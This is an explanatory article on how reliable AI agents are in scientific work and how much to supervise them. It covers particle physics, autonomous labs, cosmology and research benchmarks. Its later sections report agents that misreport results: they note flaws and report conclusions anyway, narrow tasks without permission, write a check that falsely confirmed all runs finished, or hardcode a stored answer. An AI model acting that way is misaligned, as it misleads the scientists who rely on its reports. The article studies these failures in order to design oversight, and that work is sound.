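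The team tested the system on a simulated dataset of about 108 million particles called ψ(2S), for which they had set the decay rates themselves. The main test covered ten decays of the J/ψ, a particle that the ψ(2S) often turns into, and all ten measured rates were within two standard deviations of the true values. The table shows three of these decays, followed by one that the team had left out of the main test.

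| Decay of the J/ψ into | True rate (per 1,000 decays) | DrSai's result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron and positron | 59.71 | 57.73 ± 1.69 | −3% |
| Proton and antiproton | 2.12 | 2.09 ± 0.06 | −1% |
| Proton and electron | 2.67 | 2.66 ± 0.08 | −1% |
| Two pions and an eta | 0.638 | 0.986 ± 0.076 | +55% |

Nobody has ever seen a J/ψ decay into a proton and an electron, which would break basic conservation laws. The team deliberately added such decays to the simulation. The model can't have learned their rates from the literature, so this is a cleaner test than repeating a famous measurement. However, the model relied heavily on the physicists' templates.

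The last row shows what can happen when a task falls just outside the procedure. The ψ(2S) decay releases two pions, which the program can confuse with pions from the J/ψ. The team knew this and excluded such decays, but the system still finished the analysis and gave a value more than four standard deviations too high, with an uncertainty that looks normal. A physicist who didn't know about the restriction would have no reason to doubt the result.

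In a separate test, He and colleagues ran ten requests ten times each with eight models, for an unusually large total of 800 runs. But they counted a run as a success if the system produced two plots, one of the requested quantity and one of a fit, even if the fit was wrong or the system never calculated the decay rate.

With up to nine retries per step, the better models came close to perfect on most steps. Most failures came from calling the wrong tool or filling in a form incorrectly. GPT-4o usually chose the right tool but couldn't produce valid settings for it. Newer models were not always better. DeepSeek-V4-flash sometimes failed at simple forms, which He and colleagues attribute to too much reasoning. They also acknowledge that some tool errors can bias the measured rate, so a run counted as a success could still give a wrong number.

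DrSai is available only to members of the BESIII collaboration, and its use on real measurements is still in progress. The published results show that it can repeat a fixed procedure on simulated data, but not yet how it performs in routine use.

### Many demonstrations, few success rates

*Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists 31 agent systems in particle physics and neighbouring fields, including Archi, which supports the day-to-day operation of the CMS experiment. The paper lists just four relevant benchmarks, and only *Collider-Bench* has agents rebuild collider analyses. Most of the systems are self-contained demonstrations, each with its own model, tools and tasks, so if one does better than another, nobody can tell which of these made the difference.

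Menzo and colleagues propose that physicists turn well-understood steps into tested tools with fixed version numbers, which any agent can use. A person would then have to check only how the agent chose and combined the tools. DrSai's templates follow a similar idea. But two tools that each work correctly can give a wrong answer together if they use different conventions, such as how much each simulated event counts. Some of the wrong totals in *Collider-Bench* came from mixing conventions in this way. Menzo and colleagues suggest that every tool include a description of its conventions that a program can compare with the next tool's, though no shared system for this exists yet.

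They also call for repeating runs under fixed conditions and reporting the spread and the worst results as well as the average. Some of the same physicists did this in HEPTABENCH, where each system calculated a hypothetical particle's decays five times. HEPTABENCH and *Collider-Bench* are the two studies in which agents worked through a particle physics calculation several times without help and researchers compared their numbers with a reference. DrSai's 800 runs don't count as a third because nobody has checked the numbers.

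### Literature reviews and chemistry calculations

Performance on systematic reviews is easier to measure because each review consists of thousands of small decisions. Reviewers screen the titles and abstracts of every paper a search finds, then extract the relevant figures from the studies they keep. In 2025, Cao and colleagues tested otto-SR, a system that uses language models for both steps in medical reviews. In screening, it kept 96.7 per cent of the relevant papers and rejected 97.9 per cent of the irrelevant ones. Human reviewers kept 81.7 per cent and rejected 98.1 per cent. In data extraction, otto-SR was right 93.1 per cent of the time, and human reviewers were right 79.7 per cent of the time.

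In a search that returns 5,000 papers, 100 of them relevant, these screening rates would mean missing about three relevant papers and keeping about 103 irrelevant ones. The missing papers are the more serious problem, because a reviewer can weed out the irrelevant ones in an afternoon of reading but won't notice that relevant ones are gone. If a study has 20 figures to extract and the errors are independent, otto-SR would get all 20 right for only about 24 per cent of studies. People would do worse at their measured rate, which is why careful reviews have two people extract the same data and compare. The system also follows a fixed sequence of steps, so these rates are weak evidence of how well an agent would do if it planned the review itself.

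In 2025, Zou and colleagues tested El Agente Q, an agent that turns plain-language requests into quantum-chemistry calculations, which predict a molecule's properties from the behaviour of its electrons. The agent has to build the molecule's structure, choose a method, write the input file and fix calculations that crash. It averaged more than 87 per cent success on six university-level exercises. FrontierChallenge has harder tasks and a much stricter pass mark, but the best system still passed more than half of its quantum-chemistry tasks.

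Agents probably do well on routine electronic-structure calculations because the programs are standard and report many faults. If a calculation fails to converge, the program gives an error message, and the agent can change the settings and try again. But a calculation can also converge on the wrong arrangement of electrons. The program then reports an energy without any warning, so the scientist would need to ask for a second calculation from a different starting point to find the error.

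## Bounded tasks in automated laboratories

Each attempt an agent makes in a laboratory uses material and occupies an instrument, and a heated sample cannot be returned to its original state. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, ran about 21 experiments a day, whereas SciFi's agent finished debugging its firmware within minutes.

Checking is also harder in a laboratory than on the firmware test bench, which printed a pass or a fail. A laboratory instrument produces a curve or a brightness reading, and a person or program still has to work out from it what the sample contains.

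### One cycle in the A-Lab

The A-Lab makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe a 17-day campaign to make 57 compounds that computer calculations predict to be stable or nearly so. Several specialised programs run the laboratory rather than a language-model agent, but an agent would go through the same cycle:

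1. **Propose conditions.** A model trained on published syntheses suggests up to five sets of starting powders, by analogy with similar known compounds. Another model predicts the temperature.
2. **Run the robot.** Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours and grind the product.
3. **Measure.** An X-ray instrument scans the powder for eight minutes.
4. **Compare with the target.** A neural network identifies the compounds in the powder, and a second program checks the result and estimates the amounts. The target should make up more than 50 per cent.
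5. **Stop or repeat.** If the target falls short, another program uses the reactions observed so far to choose new powders or temperatures.

Each furnace holds up to eight samples, so the team heated the samples for all five of a compound's initial recipes together, at the average of the recipes' predicted temperatures. Some recipes might have worked better at their own predicted temperatures.

People loaded the powders, cleaned the sample holders and dealt with hardware faults, which occurred at an average rate of about 3.9 per cent over a year and a half. They also analysed the X-ray data by hand when the automatic analysis fitted badly.

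By the team's current count, the A-Lab made 36 of the 57 compounds, 30 with the initial recipes and only six more by learning from failed attempts.

### Target, budget or plateau

The A-Lab stopped working on a compound when it reached the 50 per cent target or had no recipes left. Running out of recipes doesn't show that a compound can't be made. Slow reactions hindered the synthesis of 11 of the 17 compounds that the A-Lab failed to make. A chemist would normally regrind the powder and heat it again for longer or at a higher temperature, but the program didn't have that option. The team did this by hand and reported two more successes.

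Some tasks, such as making a process as cheap as possible, have no natural target. A laboratory can stop when further rounds bring no improvement, but measurement noise makes that point hard to recognise. In the protein experiments described below, repeated measurements of the same mixture typically varied by 17 per cent, and the robots tested each mixture four times. The standard error of each average was therefore about 17/√4 = 8.5 per cent. For the difference between two mixtures it was about 12 per cent, so an apparent gain of 10 per cent could easily be chance.

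Testing many mixtures makes this worse, because the best result is partly due to luck. If 7,800 mixtures were all equally good and the errors followed a bell curve, the one with the best result would still look about 30 per cent better than average. A laboratory should therefore retest the leading mixtures before deciding whether a round has improved anything.

### What the A-Lab actually made

As published in *Nature* in November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 "novel" compounds. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the published X-ray data and concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

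X-rays scattered by a crystalline powder form peaks at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged. In a Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the peaks that a proposed structure would produce and adjusts the structure until the calculated peaks match the measured ones as closely as possible. A good match doesn't prove that the structure is right, because a different structure may match equally well.

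One of the A-Lab's reported successes was MgTi₂NiO₆. In the predicted structure, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, regularly arranged positions. Chemists already knew a compound with the same composition in which the two metals are mixed at random, and Leeman and colleagues found that this known compound fits the A-Lab's data well. The robots had probably weighed, mixed and heated the powders correctly and made a real compound with the intended composition, but the A-Lab mistook it for the predicted one.

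In another case, the A-Lab's scans couldn't have shown whether MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ was ordered, because the ordered version would produce an extra peak at 9.3 degrees and the scans start at 10.

Leeman and colleagues found at least one fault in the analysis of 35 of the 36 products, including two finished by hand, that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes. In 24 cases, nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted. In 18, the calculated peaks matched the data so badly that the fit was meaningless. In eight, the team had fitted a different structure from the predicted one, and three compounds were already in the literature. Seven further products contained less than half of the target and so missed the A-Lab's own threshold. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive.

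Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, responded to early criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted further data in support of the results. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

*Author Correction*, the formal correction published in January 2026, explains that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title no longer includes the word. The team also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. It confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. Outside reviewers assessed the reanalysis.

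| | Original paper, 2023 | Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | Corrected paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds attempted | 58 | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds made | 41 (71%) | 3 (5%), none new | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | None | Not a separate category | 4 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | Not counted | 30% of 353 |

The figures 3 and 36 differ so much partly because they measure different things. The corrected paper counts a product as a success whether its atoms are ordered as predicted or partly disordered, so Leeman and colleagues' most common objection no longer applies. None of the 36 would satisfy a chemist looking for a new crystal, though most might suit one who wants a powder with a certain composition and basic structure.

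The correction also addresses at least part of the complaint about bad fits. For each of the 36 targets, the team looked for known compounds that could explain the peaks and found that a satisfactory fit needed the target. Leeman and colleagues had asked for this kind of test, but the result still relies on the team's own interpretation of the original X-ray data.

In this case, the share of accepted results that are doubtful depends as much on the definition of success as on the checker's error rates. It is 4 of 40 by the team's criterion and 40 of 43 by that of Leeman and colleagues, who include the two hand-finished products. A laboratory should therefore specify in its criterion which known substances the analysis has to rule out, and check beforehand that the instrument can tell them apart. Ordinary X-ray scans can't distinguish some pairs of metals, so the laboratory would need another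 method for those, such as neutron diffraction.

A wrong identification can also affect later experiments. The A-Lab recorded the reactions it inferred from its scans and skipped recipes whose outcomes seemed predictable from those reactions, which reduced the number of possible experiments by up to 80 per cent. A misread scan could therefore make it skip a recipe that would have worked.

### GPT-5 and the protein plates

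OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks chose a product that is much easier to measure. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how GPT-5 looked for a cheaper way to make a protein without living cells. The reaction takes place in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria. The protein glows green, so an instrument can measure its amount by its brightness. Every plate also contained known amounts of the purified protein for calibration.

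GPT-5 designed plates with 78 mixtures each, in four copies. A program checked that the volumes and ingredients were allowed, Ginkgo's robots ran the plates, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The campaign took six months.

| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What people changed before or during the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted stock solutions to make dispensing more accurate |
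| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Bought some of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the lysate and DNA; gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software, more detailed data and the paper with the best published recipe |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | Selected designs with a scoring guide written by experts |

The plates in the six rounds add up to 480, matching the paper's total, but the mixtures add up to 28,008, not the 29,527 the paper gives. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, which evidently includes plates outside these rounds.

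The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40 per cent less than the best published recipe, which cost $698. The team took the $698 figure from the publication and didn't run that recipe alongside its own, so differences in equipment or lysate may account for some of the gap.

It is also unclear how much of the saving is due to GPT-5. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. The cost per litre fell from $1,676 to about $1,283, and the yield rose from about 2.4 to 3.0 grams. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the older recipe's cost, and Ginkgo's protocol fixed both at lower amounts than that recipe used. The cost of the other ingredients fell from $60 to $26 per gram of protein. If those figures refer to the same two mixtures, the reduction in the cost of these other ingredients accounts for only about a sixth of the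 saving per litre.

GPT-5's main contribution was therefore probably finding mixtures that yielded more protein from less lysate and DNA. The largest improvement came in round 3, just after the staff had improved the lysate and DNA and GPT-5 had received new tools and the published recipe. Because these changes coincided, their effects can't be separated. Plates designed by an ordinary optimisation program would have helped to separate them, but Smith and colleagues report no such comparison.

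#### Faulty plates and manual work

Only two of the 480 plates (0.4 per cent) turned out to have fundamental design faults after the robots had run them. On one, GPT-5 had overridden a fixed volume, so the reactions exceeded the intended total volume. On the other, it had divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, and every well contained only two sugars and no protein.

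The 0.4 per cent applies only to designs that passed the checking program. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the team needed because some failed this check, but Smith and colleagues don't report how many failed. An agent without such a check would waste more plates. After the first fault, the team added a rule to the program to prevent a repeat.

Plates with sound designs could also give poor data. In early plates of round 0, copies of the same mixture differed by more than 40 per cent. GPT-5 criticised this variation in its notes, and the staff diluted some stock solutions and changed others that had formed solids. Typical variation then fell to 17 per cent. Incubation was meant to take 20 hours, but some plates stayed in for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. From round 3, the team gave GPT-5 the actual incubation times so that it could take them into account.

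Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials. But according to their list of contributions, Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, prepared the lysate, DNA and stock solutions, monitored the equipment remotely and did some experiments by hand. OpenAI acknowledges that people had to oversee protocol improvements and the handling of ingredients. All the paper's authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which also funded the work.

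#### Good in a plate, good in a tube

The $422 figure comes from reactions that staff tested by hand in small tubes, while the automated search relied mainly on 384-well plates. Two of the six finalists each yielded 3.04 grams per litre in a tube but only 0.29 and 0.72 in a plate, probably because less oxygen reaches the reaction in the wells. Among the six, the plate results did not predict which would do best in a tube, although the tube results were too close to rank reliably.

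A laboratory that plans to use tubes should therefore retest a varied selection of good mixtures in tubes, as the team did after round 3, instead of only the mixture that did best in plates. The protein also matters. When the team used one of the finalists to make twelve other proteins, only six reached levels visible in a standard gel test.

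## Deciding how much to supervise

Supervision matters most for silent errors, because a wrong result can stay in use until somebody checks it. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often agents make such errors and where signs of them appear.

### Wrong curves in valid files

*Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source agent system for cosmology, on eighteen astrophysics tasks. Fourteen were short calculations with CAMB, a standard program that predicts patterns in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Three systems attempted each calculation ten times, for 420 runs in total: GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model) without a scaffold, CMBAgent with access to CAMB's documentation, and CMBAgent without it.

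A run's output file was valid if it had enough numbers over the right range, even if the numbers were wrong. Runs without a valid file scored 0. Each other run's score was the product of two marks between 0 and 1, one for the settings the agent gave CAMB and one for how closely its curve matched the reference.

| System | Runs with a valid file | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | About 0 |
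| CMBAgent without documentation | 62% | 0.15 |
| CMBAgent with documentation | 96% | 0.85 |

Without the documentation, about 47 per cent of CMBAgent's runs had roughly the right settings but a wrong curve. These silent errors made up about three quarters of its valid files. The bare model did worse, but its failures were easier to notice because 91 per cent of its runs left no valid file. CMBAgent could rework its code for up to 50 rounds, which replaced many visible failures with files that looked fine but were wrong. An agent that is good at getting code to run may therefore need closer checking than one that often crashes.

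With the documentation, CMBAgent scored close to 1 on most calculations and almost 0 on two, which account for nearly all of the remaining shortfall. In one of the two, most runs left out a CAMB setting. Without it, CAMB multiplies each value by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π, where ℓ labels the angular scale, so the values were about 100,000 times too large at ℓ = 800. Cosmologists usually plot the multiplied values, so the wrong curve could look familiar to an expert who didn't check the units. Every run of this task also left out the contribution of gravitational waves from the early universe.

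The other four tasks were longer analyses, with five runs each. In one, the agent had to fit measurements of exploding stars to estimate the share of dark energy in the universe and the rate at which the universe expands today, H₀. These data can determine the dark energy share but not H₀, because converting the stars' apparent brightness into distances requires knowing how bright they really are. All four completed runs got the dark energy share right. For H₀, the agent had assumed that every value between 50 and 90 was equally likely. The analysis returned that assumption unchanged, and the agent reported it as a measurement. Such a result would be about 70 ± 12, close to the accepted values of 67 to 73.

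Rawat and Flek's prompt included a request to add H₀ to the fit, yet they criticise the agent for adding it without permission. The agent followed a flawed request without warning anyone, much as a new student might.

In another analysis, the agent estimated the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy. Its five estimates differed by up to a factor of about 800, and none was within five standard deviations of the published value. Comparing two or three runs could have revealed this problem, but could not have revealed the problem with H₀, because all the completed runs shared it.

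Rawat and Flek found that the agent never warned of a known weakness in its results. Its calculations ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind current models, so a laboratory shouldn't use these error rates to plan its own checks.

### Agents that notice a fault and report the result anyway

Newer models also report results that their own files contradict. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good one would have to meet. Nine agents each attempted 15 follow-ups. The agents knew the conditions, had no time limit, and could go back over their work in up to five rounds. None of the 135 submissions met every condition. In 114 of them, the paper failed at least one test of honesty, most often because it didn't match the code or its numbers contradicted the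 recorded evidence.

The pass mark was strict enough that GPT-6 Astra failed on 4 of its 15 papers despite meeting 98 per cent of the individual honesty requirements. Astra also graded all the submissions, including its own, so its lead over the other agents is uncertain.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 of 105 submissions to find out what went wrong. They say this sample covers all nine agents, but seven agents would produce 105 submissions. The sample therefore probably leaves out Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which did better than most on honesty.

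In 58 of the 64 submissions, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. In 34, it noticed that it had missed a requirement but just wrote this down or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing the problem. In 21, it narrowed the task without permission, for example by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished. The program took its list of experiments from the launch script, so it reported "41/41" even though four planned experiments had never started. Rerunning the program could not have revealed the gap. The agent would have found it by checking against the original plan instead.

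*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026) presents AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 runs covering eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 research tasks. An AI judge read the code, logs and data from each run and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. It found about 16 failures per run, of which only 8 per cent were engineering problems such as crashes.

The most common pattern, seen in 82.5 per cent of runs, was that the agent found a serious flaw in its own work, wrote it down, and reported the original conclusion anyway. One agent compared a simple model for predicting a building's heating and cooling needs with a neural network, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4 per cent lower. But the neural network had learned so little that its predictions were little better than a constant average. In its own review, the agent called the finding "uninterpretable",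 but it still opened the abstract with it.

The 82.5 per cent figure is rough. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, the judge found 81 per cent of the failures the experts had identified, and 85 per cent of the failures it reported matched theirs. The paper gives no separate accuracy for each pattern, and it treats the group that includes this pattern as less certain because such failures are harder to label.

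Both studies cover more open-ended work than a typical closed-loop task. In *Into the Unknown*, the agent had to choose its own methods, and about half of the problems had no single score to improve. In AutoResearchEval, 70 of the 100 tasks gave the agent no measure of progress. These failures are probably less frequent when a scientist specifies the method and a program checks the result. But the mistake in Fable 5's checking program could happen in any task with a long list of required runs, even if the goal is clear.

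### What each level of supervision catches

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, review the work at set points, review only the final output, or review a sample of finished runs in detail. These options catch different kinds of error, so the one that takes the most work isn't always the safest.

| Level of supervision | What it catches best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
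| Approve each step | Forbidden or irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file | Wrong results built from steps that each look reasonable |
| Review at set points | Dropped work, and errors that later stages would hide | Errors made after the last review |
| Review the final output | Missing files, impossible values, claims the report itself contradicts | Plausible wrong numbers, and work that the agent described but never did |
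| Review a sample in detail | Faults that recur across many runs | Rare faults, and errors in the runs outside the sample |

Approving each step takes a lot of attention. Runs in AutoResearchEval averaged 92 steps, so at half a minute per approval, a person would spend 46 minutes on a single run and could do little else in between. Even then, they would mostly be judging whether each action is allowed, and few people would have stopped the CAMB command over one missing setting. People also tire of approving. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a forum post summarising Anthropic's data on Claude Code, reports that experienced users let the agent act without approval more often than beginners do.

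Reviews at set points work best where an error is still easy to see, as when the physicists in the supervised LEP measurement checked the event count after each selection step. By the end of an analysis, a faulty selection may have changed the final value too little for anyone to notice. The plan is also a good point for review, because a scientist who compares it with the task description can spot a missing experiment before the agent has used any computing time.

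A reviewer who reads only part of the final output can miss problems that the agent itself reported. The abstract of the heating and cooling report gives the 22.4 per cent figure, but the agent's own objection to it appears only later in the report. Other errors don't appear in the report at all. In 72 per cent of the runs in AutoResearchEval, the code did something different from the method the agent described.

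Running the agent's program on a different problem can make a stored answer easy to catch, because the output stays the same. In one AutoResearchEval task, the agent had to search for the arrangement that best protects a quantum computer from errors. Its program contained such a search, but by default it skipped the search and wrote out a stored answer. The result alone gave no sign of this, although a comment in the code openly described it.

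Reviewing a sample works well for faults that recur. CMBAgent's CAMB error appeared in most runs of that task, so reading one or two of them carefully would probably have revealed it. The sample should include every kind of task the agent does.

A laboratory can combine these levels. For a new analysis, a scientist might review the plan and the result of each stage. Once the agent has passed enough tests, she might switch to reading a monthly sample in full while a program checks every output.

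### When a check is worth its cost

Checking an output pays if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

C < p × L × d

Here *C* is the time the check takes, *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *L* is the time an undetected error wastes, and *d* is the chance that the check finds an existing error. Suppose an undetected error would waste 40 hours, because a colleague would spend a week building on the result, and the check finds 90 per cent of errors. The middle column shows the longest the check can take and still be worth doing. The last column applies to a laboratory that checks only a sample.

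| Chance that an output is wrong | Most that a check is worth | Chance that a sample of 20 outputs contains an error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.1 hours | 46% |
| 10% | 3.6 hours | 88% |
| 30% | 10.8 hours | 99.9% |

A one-hour check is barely worth the time at an error rate of 3 per cent, but at 30 per cent even a check that takes a full working day is worthwhile.

The error rate has to come from tests, and a cautious scientist would use the highest rate consistent with her results. After 15 runs without an error, that rate is 18 per cent and it is worth spending up to 6.5 hours on a check; after 60, it is 5 per cent and a check is worth at most 1.8 hours. A laboratory that will run the same analysis hundreds of times can therefore save a lot of checking by testing more at the start.

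The loss from an error varies even more. If an exploratory plot is wrong and somebody will redo it tomorrow anyway, the loss may be one hour, and even at an error rate of 30 per cent, a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 16 minutes. If the result decides which compound goes into an animal study, the loss is hard to express in hours, and almost any check is worthwhile.

The rule also gives the value of reading the code and logs. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, access to them raised the share of faults an AI reviewer found by 31 percentage points. With the same 40-hour loss, that improvement saves an expected 40 × 0.31 × *p* hours, which is 3.7 hours at an error rate of 30 per cent but only about 22 minutes at 3 per cent. A person may do better or worse than that reviewer.

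The simple rule leaves out false alarms, which can use up most of the benefit when errors are rare. The same reviewer, with the code and logs, also flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects. If each false alarm takes two hours to rule out, false alarms take up 0.97 × 0.30 × 2 = 0.58 hours per output at an error rate of 3 per cent. The check in the table would then be worth about half an hour instead of 1.1 hours.

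A second check on an output is worth less than the first. If 30 per cent of outputs are wrong and a program catches 90 per cent of those, about 4 per cent of the outputs it accepts are still wrong. An equally good second check would be worth about 1.5 hours, compared with 10.8 hours for the first. It may be worth even less, because the errors the program misses are probably harder to catch. It therefore makes sense to run the quick automatic check first and have a person check only the outputs it accepts.

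A sample of 20 outputs can easily miss a low error rate. If 3 per cent of outputs are wrong, more than half of such samples will contain no errors, and a sample would need about 99 outputs to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. Twenty clean outputs are also compatible with an error rate of up to 14 per cent. Errors also remain in the outputs that nobody checks. If a laboratory checks 20 of 200 outputs and 3 per cent of the 200 are wrong, it can expect five or six errors among the other 180. When a sample does contain an error, the laboratory should find the cause and then check every output that the same cause could have affected.

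### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) is one of the few accounts of how much help agents get in daily work. In it, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

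The figure doesn't show how many of those tasks would have failed without help. A researcher might intervene to correct a mistake, or because she has changed her mind about what she wants. OpenAI concludes that agents still need considerable steering to succeed, especially on more complex tasks. The company used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded, excluded those with an uncertain outcome, and calls its measurements preliminary. The tasks came from AI research at a company that sells such agents, so the figure could be quite different in a laboratory that gives its agents fixed analyses with strict checks.

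The same account shows why people can't watch everything agents do. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for a combined 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. If checking took a tenth of the agents' running time, it would fill nearly a third of each researcher's day.

Anthropic seems to have reached this limit with its own software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. These figures also come from the company, and they measure how much code its engineers produce, not how often Claude needs help.

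Many scientists elsewhere also spend a good part of the time AI saves them checking its output. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of those who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of it on checks. A scientist in that group who saves eight hours a week spends more than two of them checking. By the rule above, that could be too much or far too little, depending on how often her agent is wrong.

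### What makes light supervision possible

If nobody approves an agent's actions one by one, something else has to limit the damage those actions can do. SciFi approves its work agent's actions automatically, which Liu and Gonski justify by the restrictions on the environment where it runs.

The agent works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own software that shares only selected parts of the host computer. The task description lists what the agent may use, such as a graphics processor or a folder of data. Ordinary code, not a language model, reads this list before the agent starts. The agent can see only its own task folder unless the list includes other files. A scientist can also provide the input data as read-only, so the agent can't change or delete it.

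These restrictions make step-by-step approval unnecessary for most actions on a computer. An agent that runs a careless delete command can destroy its own work, but not the raw data or a colleague's files. Incidents in 2026 showed that a clear score does not by itself keep an agent within its permitted actions, so the restrictions have to work even if the agent tries to get around them.

Network access is the main exception in SciFi. It is on by default because agents often need to download software or look something up. But an agent with an internet connection can also send data out, find a published answer, or act on other people's computers. A laboratory could install the software beforehand and switch the connection off during the run, or allow connections to only a few addresses.

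Restrictions such as running an agent in a container don't stop it from using the wrong units. To find such an error afterwards, a reviewer needs a full record of what the agent did. SciFi keeps a history of each round's verdict and main decisions, and the system can add entries to it but can't change old ones. A separate program records every exchange with the language model.

Liu and Gonski write that a run can be reproduced exactly from this record, but that is true only if the recorded replies are played back. Those replies are more useful to a reviewer than a new run because they show what happened in the run that produced the result.

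The laboratory should keep the record somewhere the agent can't write to, together with the code, input data and software versions. If someone discovers months later that a CAMB setting was missing, they can search the records for every run that used the same command, instead of rechecking every result the agent has produced.
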